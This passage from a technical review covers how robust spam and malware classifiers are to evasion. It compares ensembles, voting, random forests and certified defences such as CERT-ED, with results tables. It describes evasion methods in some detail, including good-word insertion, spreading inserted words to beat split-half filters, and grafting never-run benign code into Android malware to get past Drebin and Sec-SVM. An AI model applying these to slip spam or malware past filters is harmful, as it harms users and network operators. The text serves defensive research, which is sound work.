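This comparison overstates the any-member rule's advantage over voting because it doesn't hold the false alarm rate equal. At a total false alarm rate of 1 percent, each member could wrongly flag only about 0.3 percent of legitimate mail under the any-member rule, but almost 6 percent under majority voting. Voting members can therefore use lower thresholds, which makes each of them harder to evade. We can't tell from arithmetic alone which rule is better at the same false alarm rate.

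*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) gives an example with three small decision trees. A spammer can get the sample message past one of the trees by changing one feature, and past a majority of the three by changing two. If the filter uses only two of the trees but flags any message that either one flags, the spammer has to change three features.

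The combining rule may also explain the biometric counterexample that Biggio and colleagues cited in 2010, in which an impostor defeated a combined system by faking one trait. Suppose a system averages face and fingerprint scores and admits anyone with an average of at least 0.5. An impostor whose face scores 0.1 can get in with a fake fingerprint that scores 0.95, because the average is 0.525. If the system required people to pass both checks, the impostor would have to fake both traits, but the system would also reject a genuine user whose cut finger failed the fingerprint check.

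### Dividing SpamAssassin's tests among several filters

*Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) compares a single spam filter with ensembles that use the same features and label a message spam if any member does. It proposes hardness of evasion as the measure for such comparisons. In its model, every feature is a sign of spam, and the attacker knows all the weights and can switch off any feature with equal effort.

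The single filter was a linear SVM that used 549 SpamAssassin tests, including the nine based on the built-in text classifier. In the ensembles, the text classifier was a separate member, and Biggio and colleagues divided the remaining tests at random among either 2 or 10 linear SVMs. To limit false alarms, they penalised these errors ten times as heavily when tuning the ensemble's SVMs as when tuning the single filter. They also discarded any division that made the ensemble wrongly flag more than 1 percent of legitimate training mail. Each SVM learned from 2,000 emails in the TREC 2007 collection, and the evaluation used 55,419 others.

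On unaltered mail, the single filter caught slightly more spam than the ensembles and raised fewer false alarms. The ensembles' weighted error, which counts one percentage point of false alarms as heavily as 100 points of missed spam, was two to three times as high. When the attacker could switch off one test per message, the single filter missed about 70 percent of spam, while the ensembles missed 35 to 45 percent. The ensembles' hardness of evasion was up to twice as high as the single filter's.

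These figures probably overstate what the any-member rule achieved. A filter that fails after one change must depend heavily on a few tests, and SpamAssassin filters trained on all the tests put most of their weight on the text classifier. The ensembles isolated the text classifier, so the other members had to learn to recognise spam without it. The ensembles also produced more false alarms. A single filter allowed as many false alarms could have used a lower threshold, which would also have made it harder to evade.

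Dividing the features doesn't always help. The earlier filter has six equally weighted spam words and flags any message containing at least two of them, so a spammer whose message contains all six has to delete five. If two members split the words evenly and each flags a message with at least two of its three, four deletions are enough. The ensemble is harder to evade if each member flags a message for a single word, since the spammer then has to delete all six, but it will also flag every legitimate message that contains any of the words.

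Biggio and colleagues also tested the effect of adding detection modules, as developers often do in response to new spamming tricks. They started SpamAssassin with 119 tests and added 100 at a time, up to 619, without changing the existing weights or the threshold. This version still added up scores, so it remained a linear filter. The simulated spammer lost one unit for every point taken off a message's score and gained either 1 or 5 units for each spam message delivered. With SpamAssassin's default threshold of 5, altering a message was therefore worthwhile only if it scored below 6 when the gain was 1 unit, or below 10 when the gain was 5.

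Adding tests generally improved the filter's results and reduced the spammer's gain from attacking it. Most messages altered to evade one version of the filter did not get past the next. In the later rounds, a spammer who kept using the previous attack did worse than one who sent the spam unaltered, because the changes cost money and no longer worked.

This result follows partly from the assumptions. New tests add points to spam, and in the model every point is equally hard to remove, whereas a real spammer might remove several with one edit. Biggio and colleagues called it "rather unrealistic" to assume that the filter and the attacker know everything about each other, and noted that features may differ in how hard they are to evade. They also had to add the tests in alphabetical order, because SpamAssassin's documentation didn't include the dates when developers had introduced them.

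Their judgement in 2010 that nobody had properly supported the usual argument for ensembles therefore seems to apply to their own models as well.

### Dividing the message

Good word insertion works against a linear filter because good and bad words go into the same sum. Jorgensen and colleagues divided each email into segments and applied the any-member rule to the segments. The same logistic regression filter scores every segment, and an email is legitimate only if all its segments are. If $s_j$ is the score of segment $j$, the probability that the email is legitimate is

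$$P(\text{legitimate}) = \prod_j \frac{1}{1+e^{s_j}}.$$

People label whole emails, not segments, so training adjusts the weights to best fit this formula to the emails' labels. This is a form of multiple instance learning, in which each training example is a group of items with a single label. No factor in the product can exceed 1, so the email can't appear more legitimate than its most spam-like segment. Added words help the spammer only if they end up in the same segment as the spam.

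Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways to divide an email. Split-half cuts the text in the middle. Split-term separates the words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and neutral ones. Split-projection keeps the part of the email that lies in the direction of typical spam and the part that lies in the direction of typical legitimate mail. Split-subtraction subtracts the average message of each kind from the email.

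The experiment used 36,674 emails from the TREC 2006 collection, sorted by date into 11 batches. The filters used 500 words as features and were trained on each batch and tested on the next. The attack inserted up to 500 words, chosen at random from a list of 1,000 good words, into half of the spam messages. Only about 10 percent of the inserted words were among the filters' features. The table shows the share of spam each filter caught when 90 percent of the messages it flagged were spam.

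| Filter | Unaltered spam | 500 good words added to half the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Split-half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Split-projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Split-subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary SVM | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Half the spam contained no added words, so a figure near 50 percent suggests that nearly all the padded messages got through. Split-term was the only method that clearly solved the problem, though it missed more than twice as much unaltered spam as ordinary logistic regression. Logistic regression trained only on spammy words was a poor alternative. It was immune to the attack but never caught more than 72.3 percent of spam.

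Split-half failed because a long block of added words shifts the middle of the email, so both halves contain more good words than bad. A spammer who knows how the method works can evade it more often by spreading the good words through the message. When Jorgensen and colleagues inserted three good words before and after every six words of the original message, the share of spam caught fell from 67.3 to 50.6 percent. Word order does not affect the other three methods.

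Jorgensen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the training mail and the 500 features and added every good word among those features to every spam message. Split-term again did best, catching 74.3 percent of spam, but almost a quarter of the mail it flagged was legitimate. They considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. They did not test disguised spam words, which would weaken the segment that split-term relies on.

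### Adding a model of legitimate mail

A linear filter passes any message with a low enough score, even one that looks unlike any real email. For example, a spammer can get a message through by removing the words most typical of spam and adding a string of unrelated words typical of legitimate mail. *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2015) describes an ensemble that also checks whether a message resembles known legitimate mail.

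One member is an ordinary SVM that separates spam from legitimate mail. The other two are one-class classifiers, which learn what a single kind of example looks like and treat everything else as foreign. One of these learns from legitimate mail and the other from spam. A fourth classifier combines the three scores, and trains only on the scores of legitimate messages. If $\mathbf{z}$ stands for a new message's three scores and $\mathbf{z}_i$ for those of legitimate training message $i$, it computes

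$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert \mathbf{z}-\mathbf{z}_i\rVert^2}$$

and flags the message if the sum is too low. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$, none of which is negative, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. Lowering the ordinary SVM's score is therefore not enough to get a message through. The combination of all three scores has to be normal for legitimate mail.

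The spam test used 500 words and 5,000 TREC 2007 emails, half for training and half for testing. One attacker knew the whole system, and another trained a surrogate on 500 emails. Performance was the average share of spam caught at false alarm rates up to 1 percent. Without an attack, the ensemble and the ordinary linear SVM both did very well, while the one-class classifiers caught little spam on their own. As attackers changed more words, the ordinary SVM's performance dropped sharply, while the ensemble's declined more slowly. On malicious PDF files, the ensemble was slightly less accurate without an attack but much more robust under one.

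However, the attack may have been weaker against the ensemble because it was greedy. A greedy attack is guaranteed to find the best changes only against a linear filter, so it could miss a better combination against the ensemble's curved boundary. *Improving the security of image manipulation detection* (Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi, 2020) later used the same design to detect altered images.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

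An ensemble can also use the split among its members to recognise messages it can't judge reliably. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, let the ensemble answer "uncertain" when its members disagree too much. If $v$ is the share that vote for "malicious", they define agreement as

$$A = 2\,\lvert v - 0.5\rvert,$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. With a minimum of 0.5, the ensemble gives a firm verdict only when at least three quarters of its members agree. The rest can go to a person or a slower check, much as some spam filters quarantine doubtful mail.

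Ensemble members trained on different samples should agree about familiar examples but differ when they have to extrapolate. Smutz and Stavrou tested this on PDFrate, which detects malicious PDF files with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that vote. On about 100,000 files from a real network, the version with more training data was uncertain about fewer than 0.5 percent of the harmless files and flagged all 273 malicious ones.

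They then used attacks from earlier research that disguised malicious files as harmless, with 100 files for each attack. When the attacker knew the features, the training data and the learning method, 95 files would have got past a simple majority vote, but only 33 passed as harmless with the "uncertain" verdict. If the attacker lacked the training data or the learning method, at most 10 did. The "uncertain" verdict was much less effective against attacks that hid malicious content inside a harmless file. In one of these, 81 of 100 files passed even the better-trained version, because the detector could not read a compressed PDF hidden inside another and so its members agreed on the wrong answer.

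Smutz and Stavrou also built ensembles of 100 SVMs to test which kind of random sampling makes disagreement among them useful. The attack in these tests targeted a single SVM and came in two versions, depending on whether the attacker knew the training data. The table shows how many of 100 files the ensemble handled correctly, counting "uncertain" as correct for malicious files.

| Share of features each SVM used | Harmless files | Ordinary malicious files | Disguised files, training data unknown | Disguised files, training data known |
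|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 7.5% | 41 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 93 | 98 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% | 94 | 98 | 5 | 1 |

Sampling 10 percent of the features worked well, but sampling 12.5 percent failed almost completely, even though the two ensembles did equally well on ordinary files. A designer who tested only on ordinary data could easily choose the wrong setting. Ensembles that sampled the training files instead of the features caught no disguised files at any sample size. For word filters with averaged scores, though, sampling the messages had been more reliable than sampling the features.

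The "uncertain" verdict also helped with unfamiliar malware. Smutz and Stavrou trained a random forest on features from Drebin, the Android detector, leaving out one family of malicious apps at a time. On average, the forest labeled 75.2 percent of the omitted family uncertain and 8.2 percent malicious, while Drebin's linear SVM had flagged 50.6 percent. But the forest also labeled almost 5 percent of harmless apps uncertain or malicious, compared with about 1 percent flagged by Drebin, so part of the gain came from flagging more apps of both kinds.

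None of these attackers tried to make the members agree. The results show that existing attacks often left the vote divided, but a test against an attacker who knew about the rule would provide stronger evidence.

### Why random forests still rely on a few features

A random forest can still rely on some features more than others, even though each tree trains on a random sample of the data and chooses the best of a few randomly drawn features at each branching point. When Yang and Chen trained a forest of 100 trees on Spambase, 9 of the dataset's 57 features appeared in at least 80 trees and 22 in at least half.

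Repeated draws explain much of this. Suppose a tree has 20 branching points and draws 7 of the 57 features at each. The chance that it never draws a particular feature is $(1-7/57)^{20}$, or about 7 percent. About 93 percent of the trees therefore draw a strong feature at least once, and a tree that draws it usually uses it. In a random subspace ensemble of linear filters, each member draws its features only once, so a strong feature is missing from more of the members.

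Yang and Chen's weighted random forest makes strong features less likely to win. It first trains an ordinary forest and estimates how much an attacker could gain by changing each feature. At a branching point that a share $q$ of the training messages reach, the estimate is

$$d = q\,\lvert p_{\text{left}} - p_{\text{right}}\rvert,$$

where $p_{\text{left}}$ and $p_{\text{right}}$ are the shares of spam in the two branches. A feature scores highly if many messages reach its branching point and the two branches lead to very different verdicts. The program takes the feature's highest value in each tree and averages these over the forest. It then trains a second forest, multiplying the feature's quality score at every branching point by

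$$e^{-r d/c}.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of changing the feature and $r$ sets the strength of the correction. With $r = 1.5$ and $c = 1$, a feature with an average $d$ of 0.53 keeps 45 percent of its quality score, while one with an average of 0.01 keeps 98 percent. If $r$ is too high, the forest relies too much on features that used to be minor, and those become the new weak points.

A second version also picks trees at random for each message, so the attacker doesn't know which ones will vote. It sorts the trees into groups that share few features and draws some from every group. Ten years earlier, *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli) had proposed using randomness to hide information about a classifier.

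On Spambase, attackers who could change four features evaded the ordinary forest 64 percent of the time and the version with random selection 35 percent of the time. Attackers who did not know the trees but had no limit on changes needed an average of 4.1 changes to evade the ordinary forest and 8.9 to evade the version with random selection. Both new forests caught nearly as much unaltered spam as the ordinary one. The weighted forest without random selection was the second hardest to evade, and both new forests did better than an average of logistic regression filters trained on random subspaces.

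The attackers altered random features of 50 spam messages until each got through, noted which change had finally worked, and then changed features in order of how often changing them had worked. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph had already published an algorithm that finds the smallest change needed to evade a forest (*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, 2016). Because the attackers used a rougher method, the figures of 4.1 and 8.9 are only upper estimates of the effort a skilled attacker would need.

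### RESSAP

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (RESSAP), which Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues presented in June 2026, combines feature selection with random choice of ensemble members. RESSAP starts from an existing classifier and scores each feature in two ways. A feature's importance is its share of the total accuracy lost from shuffling each feature's values among the examples in turn. Its robustness is 1 minus its share of the total change in accuracy from adding a little noise to each feature instead. The sum of the two is the feature's resilience.

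The program then trains each classifier on a different number of top-ranked features. Half of the classifiers use the resilience ranking, a quarter use importance and a quarter use robustness. All train on data with added noise. For each new example, the program picks about a third of the classifiers at random and adds up their probabilities.

The resilience score can rate an important feature the same as one that has no effect on the classifier. A feature that accounts for 30 percent of the importance and 30 percent of the sensitivity to noise scores 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, and a feature with no effect also scores 0 + 1 = 1. Selecting from the top of the resilience ranking also concentrates reliance on a few features, because the first feature appears in every classifier built from the ranking. Yang and Chen's weighted forest was designed to reduce this kind of overlap.

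Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues tested RESSAP on 600 artificial examples with 10 numerical features, labelled by whether their distance from zero was above the median. The attacker could submit examples but see only the verdicts. The attack searched along different directions for the boundary between the classes, halving the search interval at each step.

| Version | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
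|---|---|---|
| Single SVM | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.45% |
| RESSAP without added noise | 97.2% | 36.80% |
| RESSAP without random choice of classifiers | 96.5% | 35.63% |
| Full RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.49% |

Feature selection made the largest difference, while choosing classifiers at random reduced the attack's success by only about 3 percentage points. The full version required more queries than the SVM for 78 percent of the examples, but was no harder to evade for the rest. The halving search assumes that the same query always gets the same answer, which is not true of RESSAP. An attacker who repeated each query and took the most common answer might therefore do better.

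These examples have little in common with email, where a filter checks thousands of words and a spammer adds or removes whole words. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data may not reflect real applications and that they have not compared RESSAP with other defences.

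## Voting schemes that guarantee a verdict

The tests of voting ensembles so far measured how well they withstood particular attacks, and a better attack might have succeeded more often. A certificate removes that doubt for attacks that change up to a stated number of features. It is a proof that no such attack can change a given verdict, whatever the attacker knows. For a linear filter, the greedy attack provides a certificate because it is optimal. If it needs five changes to get a message past the filter, no attack can do so with four. For decision trees and neural networks, finding the smallest successful attack can take far too long, but a vote can supply a certificate without any search if each word can influence only a few of the votes.

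### One word, one vote

The simplest scheme divides the filter's word list into groups with no words in common and trains one ensemble member on each group. Adding or removing a word then changes what only one member sees, so it can alter at most one vote. If $s$ members vote "spam" and $h$ vote "legitimate", $r$ changes can at worst move $r$ votes from one side to the other. The spam verdict is safe as long as

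$$s - r > h + r, \quad\text{or}\quad r < \frac{s-h}{2}.$$

Suppose 25 groups vote 19 to 6 for spam. After six changes the vote is at worst 13 to 12, and the message is still classified as spam. A seventh change could make it 12 to 13, so the certificate covers six word insertions or deletions. Replacing one listed word with another counts as two changes, because the two words may belong to different groups, so the certificate covers only three such replacements.

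The proof assumes that a single change can always flip a member's vote, which is often too pessimistic. If each of the 19 members needs two changes before it votes "legitimate", the spammer needs 14 changes to flip seven of them.

The proof also works in reverse, which is useful because a mail server receives a message only after any tampering. If the vote is 19 to 6 for "legitimate", six or fewer changes could not have turned a message that the filter would have blocked into this one.

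Even a unanimous vote of 25 members guarantees the verdict against only 12 changes. More groups would raise that limit, but each member would have fewer words to judge by. An email containing 200 of the listed words already gives each of 25 members only eight on average.

### Why large random subsets certify so little

In a random subspace ensemble, the members' word lists overlap, so one word can influence many votes. If each of 25 members uses a random half of the full list, about half of all words are used by at least 13 members, which is a majority. Changing one of those words could in principle overturn a unanimous vote, so the verdict isn't guaranteed to survive even one change.

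The number of words per member matters more than the overlap. The table assumes a long word list and enough members that every word appears in the same share of them.

| Share of the list each member uses | Most changes a unanimous vote can certify |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 1 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 4% | 16 |

Members that each use 4 percent of the words have as many words as those in the 25 separate groups, but they can certify up to 16 changed words instead of 12, because the same member sometimes uses several of the changed words. Reaching that limit takes a very large number of members. The random subspace ensembles that Biggio and colleagues tested on email used at least 30 percent of the words per member, so they could have certified at most one changed word, even if they had voted instead of averaging scores.

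The certificate is also hard to compute with a small number of overlapping members. The attacker wants the few features that together reach the most members. Finding them is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard in general.

In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) compared separate feature groups with random subspaces on Spambase, an email collection with 57 features. They split the features into $2b+1$ groups and trained one decision tree on each, so changing any $b$ features always leaves a majority of the trees untouched. They repeated this with new random splits until they had about 100 trees. Each feature is still used by only one tree per split.

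| Forest | Features per tree | Accuracy, no attack | One feature changed | Two features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | All | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Random subspaces | 20% | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| 3 groups | 33% | 93% | 81% | 34% |
| 5 groups | 20% | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| 7 groups | 14% | 90% | 83% | 75% |
| 11 groups | 9% | 86% | 83% | 77% |

With the same number of features per tree, separate groups were only 1 or 2 percentage points better than random subspaces. Most of the further gain came from making the groups smaller, which also made the individual trees weaker. With 11 groups, the forest misclassified 14 percent of unaltered mail, an error rate that would be hard to accept in a working filter. An ordinary forest misclassified 4 percent.

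The verdict can be wrong even when most trees are untouched, because some of those trees may have been wrong from the start. With three groups, one change reaches a third of the trees, so the correct verdict is guaranteed only if more than five sixths of the trees gave it before the change. The simulated attacker could also give a feature any value and could alter legitimate mail as well as spam, so these accuracies are lower than they would be against a spammer alone. Even so, they show that an ordinary forest is more fragile than it appeared under Yang and Chen's cruder attack.

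### Feature partitions with more members

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, applied the same idea with up to 180 members. The $\ell_0$ in the title refers to the number of features that differ, however large each difference is. They tested the method on four datasets, none containing text: two collections of small images, CIFAR10 and MNIST, and two tables of data, one for predicting temperatures and the other for predicting house prices in Ames, Iowa.

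They compared their method with randomized ablation, which uses random subsets and was the leading method of this kind. The table gives each method's accuracy on unaltered data and the median number of changed features it certified, counting misclassified examples as failures. A predicted temperature counted as correct if it was within 3°C of the true value, and a predicted house price if it was within 15 percent.

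| Data (number of features) | Partition, largest certificate | Partition, smaller certificate | Randomized ablation, largest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (1,024 pixels) | 13 (62.4% accurate) | 10 (75.0%) | 10 (64.7%) |
| MNIST (784 pixels) | 12 (87.2%) | 10 (96.1%) | 10 (93.1%) |
| Weather (128) | 4 (76.1%) | 1 (85.3%) | 1 (75.2%) |
| Ames (352) | 3 (65.5%) | 1 (84.6%) | 1 (67.2%) |

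Larger certificates lowered accuracy. Going from one certified feature to three on the house prices lowered it by 19 percentage points, and going from 10 certified pixels to 13 on CIFAR10 lowered it by almost 13 points.

The results for images also overstate what the method would offer a spam filter. Both image datasets have ten classes, and the best figures came from a second round of voting between the two leading classes. With only two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, a second round changes nothing. With a single round, the partition certified 11 pixels on CIFAR10 and 9 on MNIST, about the same as randomized ablation. On the two tabular datasets, the partition used decision trees, which ablation can't easily use, but it still did better when Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted both methods to linear models.

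How the designer divides the features can matter a great deal. A member that votes wrongly cancels out one that votes correctly, so every group needs enough informative features. On CIFAR10, giving each member evenly spaced pixels instead of random ones raised the share of images with a given certificate by up to 15.6 percentage points. On the tabular datasets, no arrangement consistently beat a random one. For a word list, the designer might put near-substitutes such as "prescription" and "refill" in different groups, so that both groups can recognise the same spam.

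The guarantee also covers poisoning, because each word influences only one member during training. An attacker who tampers with a word in every training message still controls only one vote. In the main version of the proof, the attacker cannot change the labels on the training messages.

### Voting over masked copies

Randomized ablation needs only one trained model. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, described it for images:

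1. Make thousands of copies of the image, each with all but $k$ randomly chosen pixels hidden.
2. Classify every copy with a model trained on images masked in the same way.
3. Return the most common answer.

If an attacker changes a few pixels, most copies hide all of them, and those copies look exactly as they would have without the attack. Only the remaining copies can change their votes. For an image with $d$ pixels, of which the attacker changes $\rho$, the share of copies that show at least one changed pixel is

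$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k}\bigg/\binom{d}{k}.$$

The attack can't lower the winning answer's share of the vote, $p$, by more than $\Delta$, so the answer is safe whenever $p - \Delta > 0.5$. When the copies show half the pixels, $\Delta$ is 0.5 for a single changed pixel, and even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the answer. Half-size random subspaces have the same problem.

Trying every possible mask would take too long, so the program estimates $p$ from a random sample of copies. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies and a cautious lower estimate, which makes each certificate valid with 95 percent confidence. A partition's certificate doesn't have this uncertainty because it doesn't rely on random sampling.

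On MNIST, showing 45 of the 784 pixels gave the best median certificate, eight pixels, with 96.7 percent accuracy. To certify eight pixels, about 88 percent of the copies must agree. Showing 100 pixels raised accuracy to 98.75 percent but halved the certificate to four. On CIFAR-10, the best certificate was seven pixels with 78 percent accuracy, compared with 93 percent for an unprotected model.

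A certificate gives the minimum number of changes an attack needs, and real attacks may need many more. The strongest attack that Levine and Feizi tried on the MNIST model had to change a median of 31 pixels. The smallest successful attack on a typical image therefore changes between nine and 31 pixels.

### From pixels to words

Researchers adapt the method to text by hiding words in the message instead of entries in a fixed list of features. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, replaces most of the words with a mask symbol and takes a vote over many masked copies. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK was 91.1 percent accurate on short news items with 90 percent of the words masked, and had a median certificate of five replaced words.

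RanMASK certifies only against word replacements. Masking keeps the number of words the same, so if a spammer inserts a word, no masked copy of the altered message has the same length as a masked copy of the original, and the proof fails. As Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED*, inserting one word voids any certificate that covers only replacements. This is a serious gap for spam filters, since good word insertion is one of the spammer's main methods.

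CERT-ED closes the gap by deleting words instead of masking them. Suppose the program deletes each word with probability $\delta$, and a spammer has inserted $r$ words. With probability $\delta^r$ a copy loses all of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original message. Similar reasoning covers removed and replaced words. With two classes, the formula reduces to

$$p - (1-\delta^r) \ge 0.5,$$

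which is nearly the same condition as for pixels. The certificate is the largest $r$ that satisfies it, and covers any mixture of $r$ insertions, deletions and replacements.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on a public email collection from the SpamAssassin project, with 2,152 training messages and 2,378 test messages. The messages averaged 228 words. The underlying classifier was RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on a large amount of text. Without protection, it was 98.0 percent accurate. The values in the last column come from applying the formula to the case where every copy gives the same answer.

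| Share of words hidden | RanMASK: accuracy | RanMASK: median replacements certified | CERT-ED: accuracy | CERT-ED: median edits certified | CERT-ED: highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97.9% | 3 | 97.8% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 96.1% | 11 | 97.8% | 10 | 13 |
| 99% | not tested | not tested | 84.2% | 25 | 68 |

At deletion rates of 80 and 90 percent, the typical email already had the largest certificate possible at that rate, so only a higher rate could produce a larger one. At 95 percent, an average email kept about 11 words, and the classifier lost almost no accuracy. At 99 percent, an average email kept two or three words, too few for reliable filtering.

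The scheme worked better on spam than on film reviews of about the same length. On the reviews, a 90 percent deletion rate guaranteed the verdict against only two edits and lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. A single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, whereas most spam has signs of spam throughout.

Ten edits is still a small number for a spammer. Most of the good word attacks in earlier experiments added dozens or hundreds of words, and only Lowd and Meek's best list against logistic regression needed fewer than ten. Longer attacks might still fail against CERT-ED, but the certificate does not guarantee this, and rewriting a whole message takes far more edits than it covers. Some small disguises also take many edits. CERT-ED splits text at spaces, so writing "viagra" as six separate letters counts as one replacement and five insertions.

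Huang and colleagues also ran five existing attack programs, which try to fool a classifier while preserving the meaning of the text, on 1,000 of the emails. The most effective program cut the unprotected classifier's accuracy to 36 percent. With CERT-ED at a 90 percent deletion rate, accuracy stayed at or above 94 percent under all five. The programs had only ten minutes per message, and a timeout counted as a failed attack.

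The Text-CRS method is also said to certify robustness against insertions and deletions. Huang and colleagues calculated that if the attacker can make any edit of the permitted kind, its certificates fall to zero for texts longer than two words.

### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

A fixed deletion rate suits messages of average length but wastes some of the evidence in long ones, which could lose a larger share of their words and remain recognisable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, made the rate depend on the number of words in the message, $L$:

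$$\delta(L) = \max\left(\delta_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{L}\right).$$

Every message above a certain length keeps about $k$ words on average. If the minimum rate is 90 percent and $k$ is 22, a message of 1,000 words loses 97.8 percent of them. This raises the highest possible certificate for replaced words from 6 to 31. Insertions and deletions are harder because they change the message's length and therefore the deletion rate, so the proof covers every possible combination of edits up to the limit.

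Across four text collections, including the SpamAssassin emails, the average certificate was more than 50 percent larger than with the earlier methods, and accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. The gains were especially large for the spam emails and for a collection of unreliable news. Huang and colleagues also report that the number of altered texts a typical certificate covers rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This amounts to only four or five more words, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million. They acknowledge that counting edits is a stand-in for checking whether the altered text still means the same thing.

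Other recent certificates cover different kinds of change. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) counts inserted, deleted and replaced characters, which is closer to how spammers misspell words. A word-level certificate treats any misspelling of one word as a single edit, provided it adds no spaces. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to protect search engines and other programs that rank texts against pages altered to rank higher. For malware, *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) divides a program's features into groups, then hides some of them and adds noise to others. Earlier certified malware detectors mostly worked on a file's raw bytes.

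These defences take a lot of computation. In the 2024 and 2025 tests on email, each message required 1,000 runs of the neural network for the verdict and another 4,000 for the certificate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the CERT-ED bounds to derive a substitute certificate that needs less computation and covers a set number of inserted words. Its guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over many messages, not for each one. Separate word groups avoid most of the extra computation. When the members are linear filters, 25 of them together do about as much arithmetic as a single filter with the full list, because each word belongs to only one member.

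## Attacks designed against even weights and ensembles

Most defences against evasion come without a certificate, so the evidence for them is only as good as the attacks their designers tried. The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the particular defence in use, studies how it classifies inputs, and targets the part that matters most.

Researchers in image recognition came to expect new defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they examined, most of which had already survived an attack meant to be adaptive. Designers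 had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

### The evidence sorted by attacker

The table sorts some of the main tests from earlier sections by what the attacker knew.

| Attacker | Single linear filters | Ensembles and split messages |
|---|---|---|
| Changes features at random or in a shuffled order | Worst-case deletion training tolerated missing words better than an ordinary SVM | Bagging and random subspaces improved both word filters |
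| Attacks a surrogate | Dictionaries chosen for security raised the number of words needed, but 20 changes were almost always enough | 33 of 100 disguised PDF files passed a vote with an "uncertain" verdict, against 95 with a plain vote |
| Knows every weight | Weight caps and deletion training raised the number of changes needed | Bagging helped slightly, but fewer than 20 changed words still did serious damage |
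| Designs the attack for this defence | No stronger attack exists for the same number of changes | Spreading good words through the message defeated the split-half filter |

For a linear filter, or an average of linear filters, the last two rows are the same test because the greedy attack is already optimal. They are different tests for ensembles that vote or combine scores in some other way, and few designers of those ensembles tried an attack built specifically against them.

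Even for linear filters, the guarantee lapses when one change to a file or a message alters several features at once.

### Working malware against Sec-SVM

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) attacked Drebin, the linear Android malware detector, and Sec-SVM, the version that limits every weight. When Demontis and colleagues introduced Sec-SVM, their strongest attacks edited the list of 1s and 0s that describes an app. Pierazzi and colleagues instead produced complete apps, using a program that copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, where the added code would never run. The malware was meant to behave as before, while a detector that reads code without running it would register the harmless features.

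A piece of code usually brings several features with it, and some of them may raise the score. If $A$ is the set of features that a piece adds to an app, and no weight is larger than $B$ in absolute value, the score falls by

$$-\sum_{i \in A} w_i \;\le\; |A|\,B,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of features in the set. The limit restricts how far one feature can move the score, but a piece of code with ten new features can move it up to ten times as far. The program ranked the available pieces by their total effect and added the best ones first until the app passed.

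The test used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and the attacker knew every weight. Every modified app that the program built got past the detector, whether Drebin or Sec-SVM. The program failed to build 10.5 percent of the apps meant for Drebin and 19.6 percent of those meant for Sec-SVM, which Pierazzi and colleagues attributed to bugs in a code-editing tool. Counting these as failed attacks would lower the success rate from 100 percent to 89.5 percent against Drebin and 80.4 percent against Sec-SVM.

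Sec-SVM also caught fewer of the 5,952 unaltered malicious apps in this test than Drebin did (4,108 compared with 5,330). Part of the gap came from difficulties in training Sec-SVM, and the two detectors may not have had the same false alarm rate, so the weight limits probably reduced detection by less than these figures suggest.

Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading Drebin, but Pierazzi and colleagues argued that counting features overstates the protection. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in their overall statistics from those that evaded Drebin, and modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

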